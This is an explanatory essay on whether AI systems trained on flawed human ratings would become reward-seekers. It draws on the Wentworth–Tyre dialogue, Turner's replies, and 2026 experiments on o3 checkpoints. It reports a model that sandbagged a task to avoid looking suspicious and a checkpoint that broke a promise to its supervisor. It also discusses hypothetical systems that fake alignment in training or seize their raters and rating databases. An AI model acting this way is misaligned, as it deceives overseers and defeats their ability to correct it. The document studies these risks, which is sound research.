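The influence of human ratings is often indirect. The reward model in the length experiment comes from a family trained on 26 million comparisons. Language models selected and labelled most of these, guided by a smaller set of human judgements. Developers also validate AI judges by measuring how well they agree with people. A bias in the human judgements can therefore spread to far more training data than people rated, and a check against the same kind of judgement won't reveal it.

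### What each remedy corrects

| Remedy | Error it addresses | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalties and early stopping | Neither error, but less exploitation of both | Both, including common biases of the starting policy |
| Quantilizers | Neither error, but a limit on rare hidden harms | Both, with little protection if harm is common or builds up over many decisions |
| Fresh labels | Model error on the policy's current answers | Rater error |
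| Ensembles and pessimistic scores | Model error where the reward models disagree | Errors they share, including rater error they have learned |
| Envelope sampling | Rare errors of the judge, and rater error if the experts are better judges | Errors the experts share |
| Penalties for agreement or length | Rater or model error tied to one known feature | Unknown biases, detector errors and substitution |
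| Critiques and debate | Rater error from faults people can't find alone | Preferences that don't depend on facts, and blind spots the assistants share |
| Ratings after real or simulated consequences | Rater error from not knowing the outcome | Memory errors, invisible harms and wrong predictions |
| Tests and proof checkers | Rater and model error about what they check | Everything outside the test or formal statement |
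| AI judges with written principles | Rater error that a clear rule can prevent | Biases inherited from people and new ones of the judge's own |

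## Whether maximising biased ratings would be catastrophic

In the experiments described so far, training on flawed ratings led to flattery, bad purchases and programs that failed hidden tests. In item 20, Yudkowsky predicts that everyone dies. His prediction depends on several further premises, and most of the dispute is about one of them.

### The premises of item 20

Item 20 is a short paragraph that leaves out some steps. A fuller version of the argument is:

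1. Raters err in regular, predictable ways, and a clever enough system could deceive or coerce them.
2. A capable AI system learns to predict ratings, including the errors in them.
3. Wherever ratings and true value differ in training, aiming at the rating earns more reward, so training favours systems that do this.
4. A powerful system can bring about situations in which ratings and true value differ enormously, such as a world with perfect ratings and no living people.

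Two of these premises are about the ratings: that raters err predictably, and that a powerful system can reach situations where the ratings are wildly wrong. The premise about prediction is about the system's knowledge, and only the premise about training is about the goals the system acquires.

Yudkowsky doesn't assert that last premise in item 20. He describes what would happen if a system did maximise people's ratings, and as John Wentworth points out in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, this leaves open whether training would produce such a system. Yudkowsky doubts it would. In item 16 of the list, he argues that training on an exact objective doesn't reliably create a system that pursues that objective. Natural selection favoured only the passing on of genes, yet people use contraception. He expects training to produce some other goal that people never intended. He uses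 item 20 to rule out a hopeful possibility, arguing that even a system that aimed at exactly what its raters reward would be fatal.

The least controversial premise is that a capable system will learn to predict its raters. Training corrects its mispredictions, so it should come to know their habits. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos in which a model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

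### How wrong the ratings can be

In the dialogue, Eli Tyre asks Wentworth why a reward that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction should kill anyone. Such a reward seems more likely to waste some value where it is wrong. The dispute over label noise began with the same question.

Wentworth answers that the word "bias" is misleading because it suggests ratings that are roughly right. An approximation that was close everywhere would be safe to optimise, as the earlier calculation showed, but he thinks human ratings are very far from what people want in many situations. One of his examples is a theme park visitor who spends 95% of the day queueing, although the queues make up perhaps 30% of the memory. He thinks mild optimisation for ratings like these would produce a world that looks prosperous but feels disappointing, and he says it needn't cause extinction.

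These examples support the claim that ratings are wrong, but not that maximising them is lethal. A reader's comment on the dialogue gives a more extreme case. Most people would say there is no limit to what we should spend to save one child from leukaemia. A system that acted on this answer would take everything from everyone else. But the same people also approve limited hospital budgets, and a system that learned from those decisions would have evidence against taking the answer literally.

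The lethal cases that Wentworth describes arise instead because a rating is a physical event that a powerful system could cause directly. A system might work out which places the raters look at, stage a pleasant scene there and use the rest of the world to maintain it. It might lock the raters into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button, or take over the database and fill it with good ratings. A rater with perfect memory and no weakness for flattery would be just as vulnerable to these tactics, so duration neglect and the other errors of judgement contribute little to the last premise.

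Ordinary errors do matter for the premise about training. If ratings always matched true value during training, a system that aimed at the ratings would earn no more reward than one that aimed at true value. Wentworth argues that ordinary errors provide the extra reward.

### Knowing what people want and aiming at it

Tyre suggests giving the system a trillion examples of happiness, such as picnics, camping trips and reading on a rainy day. The system's concept of happiness might not match Tyre's exactly, but it could be right in every way that matters. Tyre wouldn't mind if the concept also covered people running as computer simulations, but would be horrified if it covered unconscious imitations of people having fun.

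Wentworth agrees that an AI system would probably learn a concept of happiness much like ours, and thinks it could do so without labelled examples. If the system then aimed at that concept, the result might be all right. But it would also have a concept of how ratings come about, and training rewards it for using that concept instead.

More examples don't solve this if raters can't distinguish a conscious person from a convincing imitation, because they will label both as happy.

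The formula for how traits spread gives an idea of how strongly training might favour aiming at ratings. Suppose a model starts each task by choosing to aim at either the rating or true value, and that before training it chooses the rating on one task in a thousand. Both strategies earn the same reward on 95% of tasks, but aiming at the rating earns one point more on the other 5%. Its average advantage is 0.05 points, so training multiplies the odds of aiming at the rating by e^(0.05β).

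| Optimisation pressure (β) | Tasks on which the model aims at the rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 200 | 96% |

Wentworth's argument explains why, with enough pressure, even occasional rater errors lead training to favour behaviour that exploits them. This doesn't show that a single goal lies behind that behaviour, because the calculation assumes that the model already has a general strategy of aiming at ratings. The model could earn the same extra reward through separate habits, such as agreeing with users about politics and writing code that passes simple tests.

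### Training against drastic acts

Tyre objects that training would penalise something like the mechanical suits. Developers could put the system in a simulation where it had the chance to seize its raters, and give it a terrible rating if it did.

Wentworth replies that a system that models its training accurately would account for the simulations. Inside a simulation, it would predict that seizing the simulated people would earn a bad rating from the real ones, so it wouldn't. After release, it would predict that seizing the real raters would earn perfect ratings. This requires no long-term plan or deception, because the system follows the same rule both times.

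This is a good reason not to treat tests as proof of safety, but it isn't evidence that training would create such a system. A system that refuses to harm people would behave identically in the simulation and earn the same reward, so the test doesn't favour either one. The scenario also requires a system that can distinguish a test from reality, which some models already try to do. In one test by Højmark and colleagues, a model treated a grader's stated preference as a trap and followed the preference of OpenAI's leadership instead.

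Tyre then notices a difficulty in the hopeful view. A system that generalises too little might learn not to stab people with pine-handled knives but still be willing to stab them with birch-handled ones. It needs to learn a broader rule against violating people's bodies. But if it generalises further, to the process that produced all its ratings, it will do whatever earns a good rating, even if that means breaking the rule against violence.

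Wentworth expects a very intelligent system to generalise to maximising the ratings themselves, because the rating process is the true explanation of the ratings. But a system could learn to predict the ratings from that process without adopting high ratings as its aim, just as a student can work out exactly how a teacher marks essays and still write what they believe.

### Whether early values last

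Tyre thinks a system would probably learn "don't hurt people" before it learned a detailed theory of the rating process, because the first is simpler. Once the system understood its situation, it would have a reason to protect the values it already had. It might even go along with the raters' mistakes during training to avoid being changed, then behave better after release. Tyre admits this scenario is bizarre.

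In reply, Wentworth distinguishes fixed habits from general reasoning, in which a system uses a model of the world to search for ways of reaching a goal. People rely on a jumble of both, but Wentworth expects advanced AI to depend less on habit, since developers may keep training a system long after it can reason generally. He accepts that this might not happen if a system becomes dangerous only after release, for example when someone finds better ways to prompt it. Tyre guesses that GPT-4 was closer to a pile of overlapping habits, and says that seeing it weakened Tyre's trust in arguments about what advanced AI must be like.

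This exchange is unresolved, and later theoretical work supports parts of both positions. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a simple model of reinforcement learning in which the result can depend on the strategies that the system happens to try early on. Early lessons can therefore last, including harmful ones. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to doubt that Tyre's well-meaning pretender would persist. A system that seeks approval only as a means to something else needs extra reasoning about when to stop. If training never uses that reasoning, the system may lose it and just seek approval. Redwood Research makes this point about systems with harmful hidden goals, but it applies equally to systems with good ones.

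### Turner's reply

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, rejects the premise that training on a reward tends to produce a system that wants the reward. He sees reward as a tool for shaping how a system thinks and acts. A trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't value lifted paws, but the treat is useful because of the habit it builds. Turner therefore thinks it is a mistake to ask whether a reward would be safe to maximise, and that developers should ask what habits and values it will instil.

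Turner also points out that nobody knows how to make a trained system care about its reward, any more than they know how to make it care about people. Turner still isn't confident that training is safe, because rewards could instil bad values.

The mathematics of RLHF is compatible with this view, because its exact solution describes which answers become more common but not why a model gives them. People are another example, though a weak one. The brain's reward system shapes much of what we learn, but many people refuse heroin because they don't want to become addicts. Evolution may have built a great deal into the brain besides a reward system, so AI systems could turn out differently.

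If Turner is right, the main step in the extinction argument fails. A model that has only learned to flatter users and invent evidence has no reason to seize the database where its ratings are stored. It would still flatter and invent evidence, because rater errors can teach a model harmful habits without making it desire high ratings. Yudkowsky and Turner both deny that training must produce a system that pursues its reward. They disagree about whether the goals training produces instead are likely to be ones people could live with.

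### Testing whether models aim at their graders

By 2026, researchers could test the disputed premise on real models. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, define reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's answers, usually a program. If the grader rewards what developers want, a model that seeks reward behaves the same as one that tries to do what developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers gave models false beliefs in which the grader's rewards conflicted with what developers wanted.

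The researchers first had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, set in a fictional world. In one version of this world, OpenAI's code grader rewards double quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. In another, the preferences are reversed. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each version and compared the copies' code.

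The documents had to state both preferences, because in early trials with only one, models inferred everyone else's views from it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

The score for a behaviour is

log-odds of the behaviour when the grader favours it − log-odds when the grader opposes it

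In each case the other authority has the opposite preference. A positive score means that the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. On three other kinds of task, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

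They then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, the leadership and European law. Scores changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of the other authorities, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just better at learning from documents.

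In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
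| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. The documents mainly made it honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer could find this encouraging, since the right incentives produced honest behaviour. But it also means that the honesty might disappear if the model came to believe that nobody was grading it.

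The increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, the written reasoning of the early and late checkpoints mentioned the grader about equally often, in 30% to 32% of cases. However, training that rewarded cheating raised gpt-oss-120b's average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

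vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect didn't appear. One negative result on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 finding, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always increase reward-seeking.

The o3 experiment supports a weaker version of the premise about training than Wentworth's argument needs. Late checkpoints gave more weight to what they believed the grader would reward, but no checkpoint had to choose whether to seize control of its grader. The method also doesn't distinguish between a model that values approval for its own sake and one that values it as a means to something else. And the grader scored code automatically, so the results don't show how models respond to human raters' errors.

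### When reward-seeking spreads

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a theory of why some models become reward-seekers. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward.

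A simple calculation shows why the variety of tasks could matter. Suppose developers divide a total pressure of β = 100 equally among k kinds of task. A habit that raises the score by half a point on only one kind of task gains 50/k in log-odds. Aiming at the grader raises the score by only 0.05 points, but on every task, so it gains 5 whatever the value of k. With one kind of task, the narrow habit spreads much faster. With ten kinds, the two spread equally fast, and with a hundred, the narrow habit gains only 0.5.

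*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with an earlier toy model. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, sufficiently varied training can make it dominant.

This partly answers the objection that a collection of habits could earn the same reward as a general aim. As developers train models on more kinds of task, separate habits become a less efficient way to score well. But the theory predicts how fast reward-seeking spreads relative to other strategies, and a general disposition to do what developers intend would also work across many environments and spread just as fast if graders rewarded it equally. Reward-seeking would therefore still need rater or grader errors to gain an advantage over that disposition, and the theory doesn't show that a reward-seeker would do anything catastrophic.

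### How hard real training pushes

Another reply to Yudkowsky is that real training applies limited optimisation pressure. A second comment on the dialogue suggests that this explains much of the disagreement with Turner. Turner's arguments seem convincing to the commenter for a system like ChatGPT, which first learns to imitate people and then receives ratings for single actions, but much less convincing for a system that continually seeks out new information and acts on it.

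The reply is strongest for chat assistants. A KL penalty keeps the model close to ordinary human writing, and few ordinary answers are steps in a plot. But the penalty limits how much training changes the model and doesn't directly limit what the model does afterwards. In Wentworth's scenario, a system acquires its aim in training and then pursues it much harder in the world, where it has more options. The information bound discussed earlier also becomes more demanding as the set of outcomes a system might reach grows.

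Current chatbots don't threaten or bribe their raters, although they could easily describe a plan to do so. This is only weak evidence that they don't aim at ratings, because the plan wouldn't work when raters know that a chatbot can't pay or hurt them. Misleading raters is easier, and the models in the experiment by Wen and colleagues learned to do that.

Yudkowsky replies that weak systems don't solve the problem, because another developer will build a stronger one. He also argues that people must get a dangerously capable system right on the first attempt, because a fatal mistake would leave nobody to correct it. If that is true, experience with limited training is less reassuring than it would be in other kinds of engineering. But his argument is about competition between developers and the speed of AI progress, and errors in human ratings aren't evidence for or against it.

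### Raters who know what the AI knows

Near the end of the dialogue, Tyre asks whether omniscient raters would remove the problem. Wentworth says they roughly would, because ratings would then never differ from what they stand for, and aiming at them would earn no extra reward. In the earlier calculation, training would neither raise nor lower the share of tasks on which the model aims at the rating, which would stay at 0.1%. A system whose goal was happy people and one whose goal was ratings indicating happy people would behave identically in training but could still act differently afterwards. Which of the two emerged would depend on something else, such as which goal is simpler to represent.

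Tyre then proposes a more modest condition, that raters know everything the AI system knows. Researchers call the problem of extracting this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge". Wentworth thinks that a full solution might be enough to make maximising the ratings non-lethal, but that anyone with such detailed access to a system's internal workings should use it to set the system's goal directly.

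He also sees problems that would remain. Raters can't learn about a side effect that the system never considered. If they mark down plans whenever the system thinks about a harm, training may favour systems that avoid thinking about harms. Training could also select a harmful habit that involves no thought about its consequences, so there would be nothing for the raters to find.

Knowing everything would correct only a rater's errors of fact. A rater who knew exactly how long a painful procedure lasted might still prefer the version with the gentler ending, as most of the students in the cold-water experiment did. Someone who knew that an answer was flattery might still enjoy it. Wentworth's answer therefore depends on fully informed raters also judging well, having time to use what they know and reporting their judgements honestly.

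### Losing control gradually

In his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*, Christiano describes a catastrophe without a sudden takeover. Machine learning makes measurable goals easier to achieve, while other goals fall behind. Persuading people is easier than helping them find out what is true, and reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime. As companies and governments hand more decisions to AI, the measurements keep improving while the things they stand for get worse. People slowly lose the ability to understand and correct what is happening. Tyre mentions this scenario at the start of the dialogue, as a world in which the figures look great and the reality is "awful or hollow".

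Habits of the kind Turner describes are enough to produce this scenario, as long as training continues to reinforce whatever behaviour scores well. The system doesn't need to have high ratings as a goal or be able to distinguish a test from reality. The early steps also resemble past events, such as the shop chatbot that satisfied customers while selling them the wrong products.

Developers could fix such failures when someone notices them, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. But a company may never notice that its model repeats a falsehood if the raters, the developers and most experts all believe it. Advice can also work well for years before the harm appears, as happened with leaded petrol. Meanwhile, a model with an unnoticed fault may be used to rate its successors' answers.

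There is much less evidence for the later steps. No experiment has shown many small errors adding up to a permanent loss of control, and societies have often corrected misleading measures. When police figures become unreliable, for example, researchers can ask a random sample of the public whether they have been victims of crime. That check works only as long as nobody is using AI to make the survey results look better too. The scenario becomes catastrophic only if AI systems weaken such means of correction faster than people can repair them.
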